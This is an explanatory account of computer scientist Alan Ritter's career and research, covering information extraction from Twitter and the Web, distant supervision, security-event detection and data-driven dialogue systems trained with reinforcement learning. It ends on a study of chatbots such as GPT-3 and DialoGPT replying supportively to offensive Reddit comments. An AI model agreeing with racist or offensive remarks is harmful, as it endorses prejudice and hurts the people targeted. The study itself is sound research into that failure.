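# Alan Ritter's career, from information extraction to the safety of language models

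## Ritter's career and collaborators

Alan Ritter is a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He earned his doctorate at the University of Washington with a thesis on extracting facts from Twitter and the Web, then worked at Carnegie Mellon University and Ohio State University before moving to Georgia Tech in 2020. His early papers are about getting computers to read large amounts of text with little help from human annotators and to learn conversation from data. Many of his recent papers measure what can go wrong with language models, such as leaks of private information or a bias towards Western culture. How much his research changed depends partly on who his collaborators were and who funded the work.

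### Basic terms

Information extraction turns free text into structured records. Given a news item about a company hiring a director, an extractor should record the company, the person, the job and the date. Part of the task is named entity recognition, which means finding names and labelling each as a person, place, company or other type. In *Extracting Knowledge from Twitter and The Web*, Ritter (2012) explained that extraction would be useful for Twitter because users were writing over 200 million tweets a day, more than any person could read, and some news appeared there first. For example, the first news of Osama bin Laden's death in 2011 came in a tweet from a former chief of staff to Donald Rumsfeld.

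At the time, researchers usually built an extractor by writing guidelines on what to look for, having people label examples accordingly, and training a program to reproduce the labels. Ritter objected that labelling is slow and expensive, and that researchers have to decide which facts they want before it begins. He accepted the method for small, fixed sets of categories such as parts of speech, but thought it impractical for most tasks involving meaning on Twitter, where people write about almost anything.

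Researchers compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with known answers. For extraction the score is usually F1, which combines precision P (the share of the system's answers that are right) with recall R (the share of the right answers that it found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a text names 16 companies and a system returns ten names, eight of them correct. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. F1 is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a system gains little by returning many unlikely names to raise recall or only the likeliest names to raise precision.

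A language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and generate text. In Ritter's papers from before about 2015, "model" usually means a much smaller statistical model for a single task.

### Washington and Microsoft, 2006–2013

According to his CV, Ritter finished a combined B.S./M.S. in computer science at Western Washington University in 2006 and interned that year at the Naval Research Laboratory's marine meteorology division. His advisers at the University of Washington were Oren Etzioni, who directed the university's Turing Center, and Mausam, who goes by a single name. Luke Zettlemoyer was the third member of his reading committee.

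Etzioni's students were already working on extracting information from the Web. He had supervised Michele Banko's 2009 dissertation on extraction from web text in any domain and Doug Downey's 2008 dissertation on what researchers can learn from seeing the same extraction many times. Ritter built on both ideas in his own thesis. Downey, Etzioni and Stephen Soderland were also his co-authors on the earliest paper on his CV, a 2008 study of contradictions. Ritter then published with Etzioni and Mausam on which kinds of noun fit which relations (2010), on names in tweets (2011) and on finding events in tweets (2012). Zettlemoyer joined them for a 2013 paper on training extractors from incomplete databases.

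Ritter began working on conversation at Microsoft Research, where he did two internships. In 2008 he worked in the Knowledge Tools Group with Sumit Basu on software that generalises from a user's selections. The work led to a patent and a best student paper award at a 2009 conference on intelligent user interfaces. In 2009 he moved to the Natural Language Processing Group, where his mentors were Bill Dolan and Colin Cherry. The three published a statistical model of Twitter conversations in 2010 and a system that generates replies in 2011. Both of his early lines of research therefore date from graduate school. He returned to the group as a consultant from 2014 to 2016.

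Sources differ by a year on when he finished. The thesis has 2012 on its title page, but the university library catalogues it as Ritter (2013), which matches the date of the degree.

### Carnegie Mellon and Ohio State, 2013–2020

Ritter spent 2013 and 2014 as a postdoctoral fellow in Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department. His main collaborator there was Tom Mitchell, whose group was building a program that continuously extracts facts from the Web and adds them to its knowledge base. Ritter was one of many co-authors on the project's 2015 paper, *Never Ending Learning*. He and Mitchell also worked with Evan Wright and William Casey on detecting reports of computer security incidents on Twitter. Four years later, Wright co-authored a study with Ritter's group on Twitter users' judgments of how serious new software flaws were.

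Jiwei Li was another important co-author from this period. In 2014 Li, Ritter and Eduard Hovy of Carnegie Mellon published a method for extracting profiles of Twitter users from their posts. That year the three also worked with Claire Cardie on a method for detecting major events in people's lives from congratulations and condolences. In his later privacy papers, Ritter treats such inferences as a danger to users. Li then turned to dialogue, and in 2016 and 2017 he, Ritter, Dan Jurafsky and others published two much more technical papers on training conversation systems by rewarding them for good replies.

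By then Ritter was at Ohio State, where he became an assistant professor in 2014 and an associate professor in 2020. Two of his doctoral students, Jeniya Tabassum and Shi Zong, graduated there in 2020. A third, Fan Bai, earned a master's at Ohio State in 2020 and a doctorate at Georgia Tech in 2023. Ritter also worked with Marie-Catherine de Marneffe and Sandesh Swamy, a master's student, on forecasting the winners of contests from predictions people posted on Twitter. He was visiting faculty at Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute in 2019.

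Ritter gave a talk at Georgia Tech in December 2019 that reflected his interests at the end of this period. According to the notice, *IC Guest Seminar with Alan Ritter, Ohio State University* (2019), the first half was about extracting structured knowledge without human labels, and the second was about conversational agents that learn from data alone and how to stop them giving dull answers. These were still the two subjects of his graduate work, though neural networks had replaced most of the older methods.

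### Wei Xu

Ritter's closest collaborator is Wei Xu, an associate professor in the same school at Georgia Tech. She co-authored 20 of the 54 papers on his CV, which runs to the end of 2024. These include four of the 24 papers from before 2020 and 16 of the 30 from 2020 onwards.

Xu took bachelor's and master's degrees at Tsinghua University and a doctorate at New York University under Ralph Grishman. She later wrote a biography of Grishman that includes some of the early history of information extraction. Her publications go back to 2005, and in 2006 she co-wrote papers on summarising news events. Her dissertation, *Data-Driven Approaches for Paraphrasing Across Language Variations* (Xu, 2014), dealt with different ways of expressing the same meaning. After a postdoctoral post at the University of Pennsylvania, she worked on text simplification, mostly without Ritter, including a way of scoring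 simplified text automatically.

She and Ritter knew some of the same researchers in Seattle. Xu was an intern at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2011 and a visitor at the University of Washington in 2012 and 2013, according to her old web page at Ohio State University, and both Dolan and Zettlemoyer were on her thesis committee. Xu and Ritter's first joint paper, *Paraphrasing for Style*, came out in December 2012. It studied paraphrase between styles of language, such as historic and modern English. Their co-authors, Dolan, Cherry and Grishman, included mentors of both students.

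In 2013 Ritter and Xu also published separate papers on distant supervision, which trains an extractor on labels produced by matching text to an existing database. Both papers addressed the problem of facts missing from the database. Xu's co-authors were Raphael Hoffmann, Le Zhao and Grishman, and Ritter's were his Washington advisers and Zettlemoyer.

Their 2014 paper on Twitter paraphrases, written with Dolan, Chris Callison-Burch and Yangfeng Ji, combined the two interests. The aim was to recognise when two tweets mean the same thing even if they share few words, as with "oscar nom'd doc" and "Oscar-nominated documentary". Human annotators judged only whether a pair of tweets matched, and the model inferred which words in one corresponded to which words in the other. Ritter's thesis also aimed to reduce labelling in this way.

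From 2015 they helped run a workshop on "noisy user-generated text", meaning the misspelt, abbreviated and slangy writing that people post online. Ritter helped organise every edition from 2015 to 2021, and both were among the editors of the tenth workshop's proceedings in 2025. The workshop also runs shared tasks, in which research groups build systems for the same problem and compare results. Ten teams entered the 2016 task on recognising names in tweets.

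Xu joined Ritter's department at Ohio State. While there, she reviewed seven kinds of language style in *From Shakespeare to Twitter* (Xu, 2017). She also designed a course there on social media and text analytics, and Ritter taught a course of that name in 2018 and 2020. They co-supervised Tabassum's doctorate, and later both moved to Georgia Tech in the same year. Georgia Tech's *Welcome New IC Faculty*, from September 2020, introduced them among seven new members of the School of Interactive Computing. It described Ritter as a specialist in reading text with minimal supervision and Xu as a specialist in paraphrase and writing assistance. Neither description mentioned privacy or cultural bias.

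Ritter's and Xu's groups overlap heavily at Georgia Tech. Xu co-advises four of the eight doctoral students on Ritter's CV: Duong Minh Le, Jonathan Zheng, Geyang Guo and Junmo Kang. The two groups have worked together on misinformation in several languages, a cooking assistant, and whether a fixed budget is better spent on labeled data or on computing.

Not all the newer work came from Ritter's own group. Tarek Naous led the 2024 paper on cultural bias in language models, and Yao Dou led the one on the personal details that people reveal in online posts. Both were Xu's doctoral students, and her list of students shows no co-adviser for either. Ritter is a senior co-author of both papers, but he seems to have moved into these subjects at least partly through a shared programme with Xu.

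### Georgia Tech since 2020

Ritter joined Georgia Tech as an associate professor and still appears to hold that rank in late 2026. Georgia Tech's *Professor, Student to Design Collaborative AI Systems Through Microsoft Fellowships* described him as an associate professor on 30 April 2026. Three colleagues from his school became full professors that spring, but Georgia Tech's *Honoring Faculty Promotions, Spring 2026* (2026) does not list him. His homepage still gave his rank as associate professor in June, as did his Georgia Tech profile in August.

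Besides Xu, Ritter has two regular collaborators on privacy research. Sauvik Das, who studies how people manage privacy and security, worked on the project about personal details in posts and on a later one that estimates how easily a text could identify its author. James Hays, a computer vision researcher, joined when the group began studying how precisely a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) can tell where someone took a photograph. Ethan Mendes, one of Ritter's doctoral students, led the first photograph paper in 2024. Das and Hays co-wrote a follow-up in 2026, which Georgia Tech includes among Ritter's recent work.

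Ritter is also a researcher in AI-CARING, an institute for AI that helps people with everyday care. Sonia Chernova of Georgia Tech leads the institute, which has a grant of nearly $20 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). According to AI-CARING, Ritter's part is to develop safe dialogue assistants that could help older people live independently. His group began with cooking and found that chatbots such as ChatGPT tend to give the steps of a recipe in the wrong order. Xu also belongs to the institute, according to Georgia Tech.

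Ritter was a program chair of NAACL 2025, along with Luis Chiruzzo and Lu Wang. NAACL is the conference of the Nations of the Americas Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and its program chairs oversee the reviewing and selection of papers. Ritter had earlier been a senior area chair at several conferences, most often for information extraction.

### Grants

By the end of 2024, Ritter had been the principal investigator, or lead researcher, on 11 grants worth about $4.3 million. Roughly three quarters of the money came from DARPA, which funds research for the US Defense Department, and IARPA, which does the same for US intelligence agencies.

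| Years | Funder | Sum | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | NSF | $151,000 | Extracting events from revisions to a knowledge base |
| 2016–2019 | IARPA | $507,000 | Extracting cybersecurity knowledge from text in real time |
| 2017 | CMU Software Engineering Institute | $40,000 | Events and relationships for situational awareness |
| 2017–2021 | DARPA | $600,000 | The spread of information through social networks |
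| 2018 | Amazon | $50,000 | Conversation in question answering |
| 2019–2024 | NSF (CAREER) | $500,000 | Large-scale learning for information extraction |
| 2019–2023 | IARPA | $850,000 | Searching for information across languages |
| 2019–2023 | DARPA | $800,000 | Automating the design of molecules |
| 2022–2024 | IARPA | $491,467 | Attribution and effacement |
| 2024–2025 | Sony | $100,000 | Adapting dialogue systems to other languages and cultures |
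| 2024–2026 | Ford | $231,938 | A reliable chatbot for repairs |

Up to 2019, most of this money was for finding information in text. The NSF CAREER award, which supports early-career faculty, was for extraction in general, and even the molecule grant paid for an extraction system, a searchable database of chemical reactions. Dialogue was a small part of the funding in 2018 and a larger part from 2024. The grant closest to privacy is the 2022 IARPA grant for attribution and effacement. In this field, attribution usually means working out who wrote a text, and effacement means removing the traces that identify the writer. Grants follow a researcher's plans only loosely, since agencies choose the topics of their programmes. Still, for most of his time as a professor, Ritter's funders paid him to extract more information from text, and his papers on the risks of doing so came mainly after 2020.

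## Extracting facts from text with few labels

Ritter's thesis tests, on several tasks, the hypothesis that programs have to learn meaning from unlabelled data when text is as large and varied as Twitter or the Web, because people cannot annotate enough examples. Labelling is expensive and requires choosing categories in advance. Ritter also pointed out that some categories of meaning are far more common than others, so any sample small enough to annotate contains only a few examples of most of them. But large collections are repetitive, and a name that is unclear in one message may be clear in many others.

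One chapter describes a program that learned which kinds of noun fit a relation, for example that companies go before "is headquartered in" and places go after it. The program had no list of categories and inferred them from a large set of phrases from the Web. At a precision of 0.9, its recall was 85% higher than that of an earlier method based on word similarity.

### T-NER: names in tweets

*Named Entity Recognition in Tweets* (Ritter, Clark and colleagues, 2011) applied the idea to names. Standard tools were trained on newspapers and did badly on tweets. A leading part-of-speech tagger was right about 97% of the time on news but 80% on tweets. One reason is that spelling varies so much on Twitter. The team found more than 50 versions of "tomorrow", from "2moro" to "tmrw". Another is that capital letters are a much less reliable clue to names on Twitter than in newspapers. Given a tweet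 that began "Yess! Yess! Its official Nintendo announced today", Stanford University's entity recogniser labelled "Yess" as an organisation and Nintendo as a location.

Their system, T-NER, first finds where each name begins and ends. For this step, the team used 2,400 hand-labelled tweets, groups of similar words from 52 million unlabelled tweets, and a classifier that predicts whether the capitals in a tweet are informative. T-NER scored an F1 of 0.67 at finding names, against 0.44 for the Stanford recogniser.

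The second step gives each name one of ten types, such as person, company, band or TV show. Most of these types are too rare for a labelled sample to cover, so the team took lists of names from Freebase, a large open database. Looking names up in these lists alone had an F1 of only 0.38. About 35% of the names in their data were on more than one list ("China" could be a country, a band, a person or a film), and 30% were on none.

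T-NER uses a topic model called LabeledLDA to choose among a name's possible types. A topic model treats a document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. Here each name has its own "document", made up of all the words that occur in or near the name in any tweet, and the topics are the ten types. Freebase limits which types a name can have, but a name missing from Freebase can have any of the ten. The team ran the first step on 60 million tweets and kept the 23,651 names that appeared at least 100 times.

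The program starts by giving every context word a random type. It then goes through the words repeatedly, and for each word w near a name e it picks a new type t with probability proportional to

(C(e,t) + α) × (C(t,w) + η) / (C(t) + Vη)

C(e,t) is the number of other words near e that currently have type t, C(t,w) is how often w has type t anywhere in the data, and C(t) is the total number of words with type t. V is the vocabulary size, and α and η are constants that keep rare combinations possible. The first factor is larger for types that are already common for this name, and the second is larger for types in which this word is common. The team repeated the process 1,000 times.

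Freebase lists "Amazon" as a company and a location, so the other types are ruled out from the start. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after training, 80% of the words near "Amazon" have the type company and 20% have the type location. If a new tweet contains no useful clue, the best guess is company. If it contains "river", and that word is 20 times as likely near a location as near a company, the odds of location to company become 0.2 × 20 to 0.8 × 1, which makes location about 83% likely. The real system used repeated sampling for this step as well, because it worked slightly better than a single calculation.

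The same process can also handle names missing from Freebase. One tweet read only "KKTNY in 45min", but "KKTNY" appeared in other tweets with words like "watching" and "premieres", which pointed to a TV show (*Kourtney & Kim Take New York*).

The team compared LabeledLDA with lookup, with a classifier trained on hand-labelled names, and with co-training, an older method that starts from names of known type and uses them to label others. These are the F1 scores for some of the types:

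| Type | Names tested | LabeledLDA | Lookup | Co-training | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 436 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Company | 162 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Film | 34 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| TV show | 31 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| All ten types | 1,450 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

LabeledLDA beat co-training by 25% overall. The results for each type also fit the thesis well. Hand labels worked best for people, the most common type, and almost completely failed for films and TV shows. More labels would presumably have narrowed the gap, but a random sample would have to be very large to include many TV shows.

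With both steps, T-NER had an F1 of 0.59 on people, places and organisations, double the Stanford recogniser's 0.29. A version that replaced LabeledLDA with co-training in the second step scored 0.49, so about two thirds of the improvement over Stanford did not depend on LabeledLDA. Much of that two thirds probably came from the 2,400 labelled tweets rather than from unlabelled data.

### Distant supervision and missing facts

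T-NER's use of Freebase is a form of distant supervision. The method is more often used to extract relations between two things, such as a person and an employer. If a database records that Tim Cook works for Apple, the program treats sentences that mention both as examples of the employer relation, so no one has to label the sentences by hand.

Some of the resulting labels are wrong. "Tim Cook praised Apple's record revenue" mentions both names but does not state who employs Cook, so it is a false positive. An incomplete database causes the opposite error. If it has no employer for John P. McNamara, a sentence that calls him a professor at Washington State University becomes a false negative. Such gaps are common, and filling them is the reason for extracting facts from text.

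Whether a database omits a statement also depends on whether the statement is true. Ritter illustrated the problem in his thesis with a coin whose result is hidden half the time when it lands tails but only a fifth of the time when it lands heads. If the coin is fair, heads will make up about 62% of the visible results, and anyone who ignores the hidden ones will think it is biased. Similarly, a database contains some of the true statements and almost none of the false ones, so a missing statement may be true or false.

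Ritter, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Missing Data in Distant Supervision for Information Extraction*, started from MultiR, a system that followed two strict rules. If a fact was not in the database, no sentence could express it, and if it was in the database, at least one sentence had to. They replaced the rules with penalties. For each pair of names, their system chooses the relation z_i in each sentence s_i (or none) that gives the highest total for

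Σ_i score(z_i, s_i) + α_MIT × (extracted facts in the database) − α_MID × (extracted facts not in the database)

The score measures how well a sentence's wording fits a relation. MIT stands for "missing in text" and MID for "missing in database". Suppose interpreting a sentence about McNamara as an employer relation adds 2 points, and the penalty α_MID is 3. With one such sentence, the system leaves the fact out. With two, the 4 points exceed the penalty, so it accepts the fact even though the database lacks it. Infinite penalties would restore MultiR's strict rules.

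The penalties can also vary. The team raised α_MID for names that appear often in Freebase. Freebase is likely to have most of the important facts about Barack Obama, so a new "fact" about him is more suspicious than one about Donald Parry, a rugby league player of the 1980s. The team also varied α_MIT by relation, because a sentence that mentions Moscow and Russia is more likely to express that Moscow is in Russia than that it is the capital.

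They tested the system on *New York Times* articles and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is larger when a system stays precise as it finds more of the answers. When evaluated against human labels, the version with fixed penalties scored 17% higher than MultiR, and the version with varying penalties scored 27% higher. The fixed-penalty version roughly matched the method that Xu and her co-authors published the same year, and the varying-penalty version beat it by 10%.

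A second test used facts held out from Freebase as the answer key. Here the new system found about twice as many facts as MultiR but was generally less precise. The lower precision reflects a weakness of the test as much as of the system, since a true fact missing from Freebase counts as a mistake. On names in tweets, the method doubled MultiR's score but fell short of LabeledLDA, which copes better with very ambiguous names.

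### Computer security on Twitter

Ritter's next project, *Weakly Supervised Extraction of Computer Security Events from Twitter* (Ritter, Wright and colleagues, 2015), started from even less. The team wanted an analyst to be able to set up an extractor for a new kind of event from 10 to 20 past examples. They tried this on hijacked accounts, data breaches and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic.

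The analyst supplies a keyword, such as "ddos", and a list of victims and dates, such as Spamhaus on 18 March 2013. For each victim, the program collects tweets from that date that contain the keyword and the victim's name, and learns what they have in common. It then looks for new events in the live stream, using the 2011 tools to find names. In about a month of tweets it found 4,014 possible hijackings, 570 possible denial-of-service attacks and 1,738 possible breaches. Many were false alarms, such as advertisements for protection against attacks or a "breach" of a ceasefire in Syria.

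All the analyst's examples are real events, so the program has no examples of false alarms to learn from. A common shortcut was to treat every unlabelled candidate as false, which causes the same trouble as treating every fact missing from a database as false. Instead, the team asked for an estimate of the share of candidates that were real, and trained the classifier to maximise

log-likelihood of the known events − λ × D(estimated share ‖ predicted share) − a penalty on large weights

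D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two shares are equal and grows as they become more different. The classifier can therefore label any particular candidate as real, as long as the overall share labeled real stays close to the estimate.

The team labelled 200 candidates of each kind to check the results. The new method had an area under the curve of 0.72 for hijackings, 0.46 for denial-of-service attacks and 0.68 for breaches. The shortcut scored 0.42, 0.25 and 0.44. But a classifier trained only on the known events, without the unlabelled ones, scored 0.68, 0.44 and 0.64, so most of the gain came from dropping the false assumption and only a little from the unlabelled data. The team also checked one reported attack, on the site weasyl.com, against a company's network records. The number of devices sending the site a type of packet associated with such attacks had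 risen more than a thousandfold.

By 2019 Ritter's group was also using Twitter to judge how serious cybersecurity threats were. In *Analyzing the Perceived Severity of Cybersecurity Threats Reported on Social Media*, Zong, Ritter and colleagues (2019) wanted to give earlier warning of dangerous software flaws. The US government lists flaws with severity scores in its National Vulnerability Database, but typically about a week after they are first reported online.

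This time the group relied on labels. Five crowd workers read each of 6,000 tweets and decided whether it described a threat to a named target. For 1,966 of the tweets that did, ten workers per tweet judged whether its author thought the threat was severe. At 20 cents for every ten tweets a worker labeled, the labels cost roughly $1,000. This is consistent with the thesis, which had accepted hand labels for small, fixed sets of categories. It suggests that crowdsourcing had made hand labeling affordable for some questions of meaning.

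Even people found severity difficult to judge, and the workers agreed only moderately with the researchers. The better of two classifiers had an area under the curve of 0.65. Pooling many tweets about the same flaw gave more useful results. The group matched tweets to 1,409 flaws by looking for official identification numbers in the pages the tweets linked to, and used only tweets posted at least five days before the database entry. Of the 50 flaws that the system ranked as most serious, 43 later received a high severity score. Ranking flaws by the number of tweets did significantly worse. *WIRED* covered the study in March 2019, according to Ritter's CV.

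### Extraction with large language models

At Georgia Tech, Ritter returned to recognising names in text with a student, Shuheng Liu. For almost 20 years researchers had compared entity recognisers on CoNLL-2003, a set of labelled Reuters articles. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, had defined four types of entity: people, locations, organisations and miscellaneous. The test articles date from December 1996. Scores had kept rising, but systems might have become overfitted to this test, or might fail on newer text.

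Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, labelled Reuters articles from December 2020 to make a new test set about the same size as the original. They trained more than 20 models on the original data and compared each model's scores on the two tests. The Stanford recogniser that T-NER had beaten in 2011 lost 13% of its F1 on the new articles, and one neural network from 2016 lost 20%. The RoBERTa and T5 families of language models lost almost nothing, and their larger versions gained slightly.

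They found no sign that researchers had overfitted to the old test. On average, each one-point gain on the old articles came with a 2.7-point gain on the new ones, whereas overfitting would have made the gain on the new articles the smaller of the two. When they reshuffled the original articles into new training and test sets, most models did slightly better than before. They attributed most of the decline to the age of the text used for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from unlabelled text. The old labels were still useful for training, since a version of RoBERTa trained on a tenth of them did better on the 2020 articles than on the 1996 ones. The paper won a Reproduction Award at ACL 2023, a leading conference in the field.

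The result supports the thesis's hypothesis, though in a form that Ritter did not foresee in 2012. The models learn mostly from unlabelled text, but through general pre-training instead of a topic model built for each task. Later models need even fewer labels. Bai, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Schema-Driven Information Extraction from Heterogeneous Tables*, gave language models a table and a written description of the records to extract. Without labels for the task, the models achieved F1 scores from 0.74 to 0.96 on tables from web pages and from papers on machine learning, chemistry and materials science. Researchers still have to decide which facts they want, as Ritter had complained in his thesis, but they can now change that decision by editing a description instead of labelling a new collection.

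Extracting facts remains harder in languages with little text of any kind. Chen, Shah and Ritter (2025), in *Translation and Fusion Improves Cross-lingual Information Extraction*, had models use an English translation alongside the original text. This raised GPT-4's F1 score for finding names in such languages by 5 points.

Ritter's group has since used extraction to study language models themselves. In *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2025) built LLMEvalDB, a database of published test results. A language model finds relevant papers and extracts each result with details of the experiment. This took over 93% less work than surveying papers and collecting data by hand. As a check, the team reproduced the main findings of a recent manual survey on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. They also studied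 the effect of adding worked examples to a prompt, which the survey had not covered, and found that the examples help with coding and with tasks that combine text and other media, but make little difference in mathematics.

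## Dialogue systems, harmful replies and prompt injection

### Learning conversation from Twitter

Ritter wanted to study conversation without hand labels, as he had with extraction. Researchers usually used such labels to train programs to recognise dialogue acts, the roles that messages play in a conversation (question, answer, reaction). In *Unsupervised Modeling of Twitter Conversations*, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2010) pointed out that each new medium might need its own set of acts. They collected 1.3 million Twitter conversations in the summer of 2009, of which 69% consisted of a post and one reply.

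Their model treats a conversation as a chain of acts, which it infers from the conversations themselves. Each act depends on the one before it and has its own probabilities over words. An early version tended to group posts by topic instead, and one of its "acts" was a collection of posts about food. The team then let each word come from one of three sources: the act, the topic of the conversation, or general English. They trained this version on 10,000 conversations with the number of acts set to ten, and eight made sense to them. Three were ways of starting a conversation: saying what one is doing, passing on a link or quotation, and asking one's followers a question.

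The team tested the models without labelled data by using each one to find the most likely order for the posts in unseen conversations, then comparing that order with the real one. The version with a separate source for topics did worse than a version without one, probably because neighbouring posts often share a topic, but its dialogue acts were much easier to interpret. The team's long-term aim was a conversational agent that learned from data.

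### Replying as translation

The same three researchers built a simple version the next year. In *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011) treated replying as a form of translation. A statistical translation system learns from pairs of sentences in two languages which phrases tend to correspond, and builds new sentences out of those phrases. Their system used Twitter posts as the first language and the replies to them as the second. This approach is plausible because replies often mirror posts. For example, when someone wrote that a soup "smells gorgeous", another user bet that it "looks delicious too".

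For a post s, the system looks for the reply r with the highest score. The main parts of the score are

0.2 log P(s|r) + 0.2 log P(r|s) + 0.5 log P(r) − 0.2 J(s,r)

The first two terms measure how well the phrases in the reply go with those in the post, in both directions. P(r) is higher for replies that read like ordinary tweets. J measures how many words the matched phrases share.

The team added the last term, a penalty, because standard translation software mostly repeated the post. Its answer to the soup tweet was "i'm slowly making this soup ...... and you smell gorgeous!" Posts and replies are in the same language, so most words are linked most strongly to themselves. The team also removed pairs in which one phrase contained the other.

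Translation software is also designed for sentence pairs in which most words have a counterpart, but much of a reply has none in the post. The standard tool found an average of 14 reliable word matches per sentence pair in French and English news, but 1.7 in the Twitter data. The team therefore considered every pairing of phrases of up to four words and kept the five million pairs with the strongest statistical association. These included "wish me luck" paired with "good luck", and "my birthday" with "happy birthday".

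To evaluate the system, they showed crowd workers a post with two replies and asked which was better. Each comparison used 200 posts and three workers per post.

| Alternative reply | Posts where most workers preferred the translation system |
|---|---|
| A random common reply | 88% |
| The reply to the most similar post in the data | 65% |
| The reply in the data most similar to the post itself | 59% |
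| The same system with standard word matching | 58% |
| The real human reply | 15% |

The team had not expected to beat the two methods that copy a reply from the data, since people had written those replies and the translation system generated its own, often with mistakes. Workers seem to have cared more about whether a reply suited the post than about its mistakes. The 15% against real replies is also better than it looks, because the team had removed human replies that ignored the post. But the system was given only a single post, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle longer conversations.

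### Rewarding replies that keep a conversation going

By 2016 neural networks had largely replaced phrase tables. A typical network was trained to make the replies in its data as probable as possible, and it then replied to messages word by word. These networks often answered "I don't know", which is common in the data and fits almost any message. When two copies exchanged messages, they soon got stuck, for example repeating "See you later" to each other.

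Li, Monroe and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, 2016) tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. They first trained a network in the usual way on about 80 million pairs of lines from film and television subtitles. They then adjusted it to favour replies closely tied to the message, and used the adjusted network as the starting point for simulated conversations.

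In the simulation, one copy of the network replies to a message from the data, the second copy replies to that, and so on. Training starts with conversations of two turns and increases to five, with five candidate replies at each turn. Each reply a receives three rewards.

The first is for being easy to answer. The team wrote a list S of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and measured how unlikely they were as answers to a:

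r1 = −(1/N_S) Σ_s (1/N_s) log p(s|a)

N_S is the number of replies on the list and N_s is the number of words in the dull reply s.

The second reward is for adding something new. The network represents each turn as a list of numbers, h, and the cosine of two such lists is close to 1 when the turns are similar. For two consecutive turns by the same speaker,

r2 = −log cos(h_old, h_new)

If the cosine is 0.9, the reward is about 0.1, and if it is 0.2, the reward is about 1.6.

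The third is for coherence. Here q is the message that a answers and p is the turn before it:

r3 = (1/N_a) log p(a|q,p) + (1/N_q) log p_back(q|a)

The first part is higher when the reply is likely given the conversation so far. The second uses a network trained in reverse, and is higher when one could guess the message from the reply. "I don't know" does badly on the second part because it could follow nearly anything. The total is

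r = 0.25 r1 + 0.25 r2 + 0.5 r3

In an invented example, a reply that repeats the speaker's last turn scores 3, 0.1 and −4, where the third score is for coherence. A fresher but slightly less coherent reply scores 4, 1.6 and −5. Their weighted totals are about −1.23 and −1.10, so the fresher reply ranks higher. If its coherence score fell to −6, it would rank lower.

After each simulated conversation, the program changes the network's parameters in the direction

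Σ_i ∇ log p(a_i|p_i,q_i) × Σ_i r(a_i)

The first sum gives the direction of change that makes the replies in that conversation more probable, and the second is the conversation's total reward. Replies from conversations with high totals therefore become more probable relative to those from conversations with low totals. A reply with a modest reward of its own can still gain probability if it leads to higher rewards later.

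The trained network kept conversations going for an average of 4.48 turns before a dull or repetitive reply, against 2.68 for the standard network and 3.40 for the network at the start of the simulations. This measure favours the new method, because it ends a conversation at the kind of dull phrase that the training penalised. The human judgments are better evidence. Judges compared the network with its own starting point:

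| Judgment | New network better | New network worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of answering a single reply | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Rewarding later turns made the conversations much better, as intended, but hardly improved single replies. The network still sometimes drifted off the subject, and because r2 compares only consecutive turns, it did not detect longer loops. In one simulation, the two copies kept asking each other's name and age. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ideally people would supply the rewards.

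### Was it "some of the earliest work"?

On his Georgia Tech profile page, Ritter writes that he contributed to "some of the earliest work" on fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a large amount of data, as the 2016 paper did. The paper appeared six years before ChatGPT, whose developers also used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human judgments.

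Li and colleagues' work was some of the earliest of its kind, but not the first. Satinder Singh and others had applied reinforcement learning to spoken dialogue systems by 1999, but such systems relied on templates or a carefully limited set of choices. A closer precedent is *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, which Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and others published in 2015. They too started from a network trained in the ordinary way and used reinforcement learning to improve whole sequences of words. Li and colleagues credited them with inspiring the approach and copied their practice of gradually applying reinforcement learning to more of each sentence. They also cited 2016 work by Pei-Hao Su and others, which combined reinforcement learning with neural text generation for practical tasks. Li and colleagues added open-ended chat and rewards that depended on several future turns.

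Ritter's own share is harder to establish, because the paper has no statement of who did what. He was the third of six authors. Jiwei Li, then at Stanford, came first, and Dan Jurafsky, also of Stanford, came last, the usual place for the senior researcher in this field. Ritter was a consultant to Microsoft's language group at about that time, and two other co-authors, Michel Galley and Jianfeng Gao, worked at Microsoft. The paper also continued research on learned replies that began partly with the 2011 system. Ritter seems to have been a contributor, but not the project's leader.

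### Agreeing with offensive comments

A model that learns by imitation picks up whatever people tend to write, including insults and prejudice. It can also learn to give harmful replies from text that contains no offensive words, since even "I agree" is offensive after a racist comment. The people who reply to a comment are also self-selected. If most users reply to an offensive comment only when they share its view, the replies will mostly be supportive, and a model will learn that support is the normal response.

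In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern in 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. They drew half the threads from forums known for offensive content, and chose half because a classifier rated the last comment as offensive. They then had OpenAI's GPT-3 and DialoGPT each add a reply to every thread. A Microsoft team that included Dolan, Galley and Gao had trained DialoGPT on 147 million Reddit threads. Five crowd workers per thread marked which comments were offensive and whether each comment agreed with those before it.

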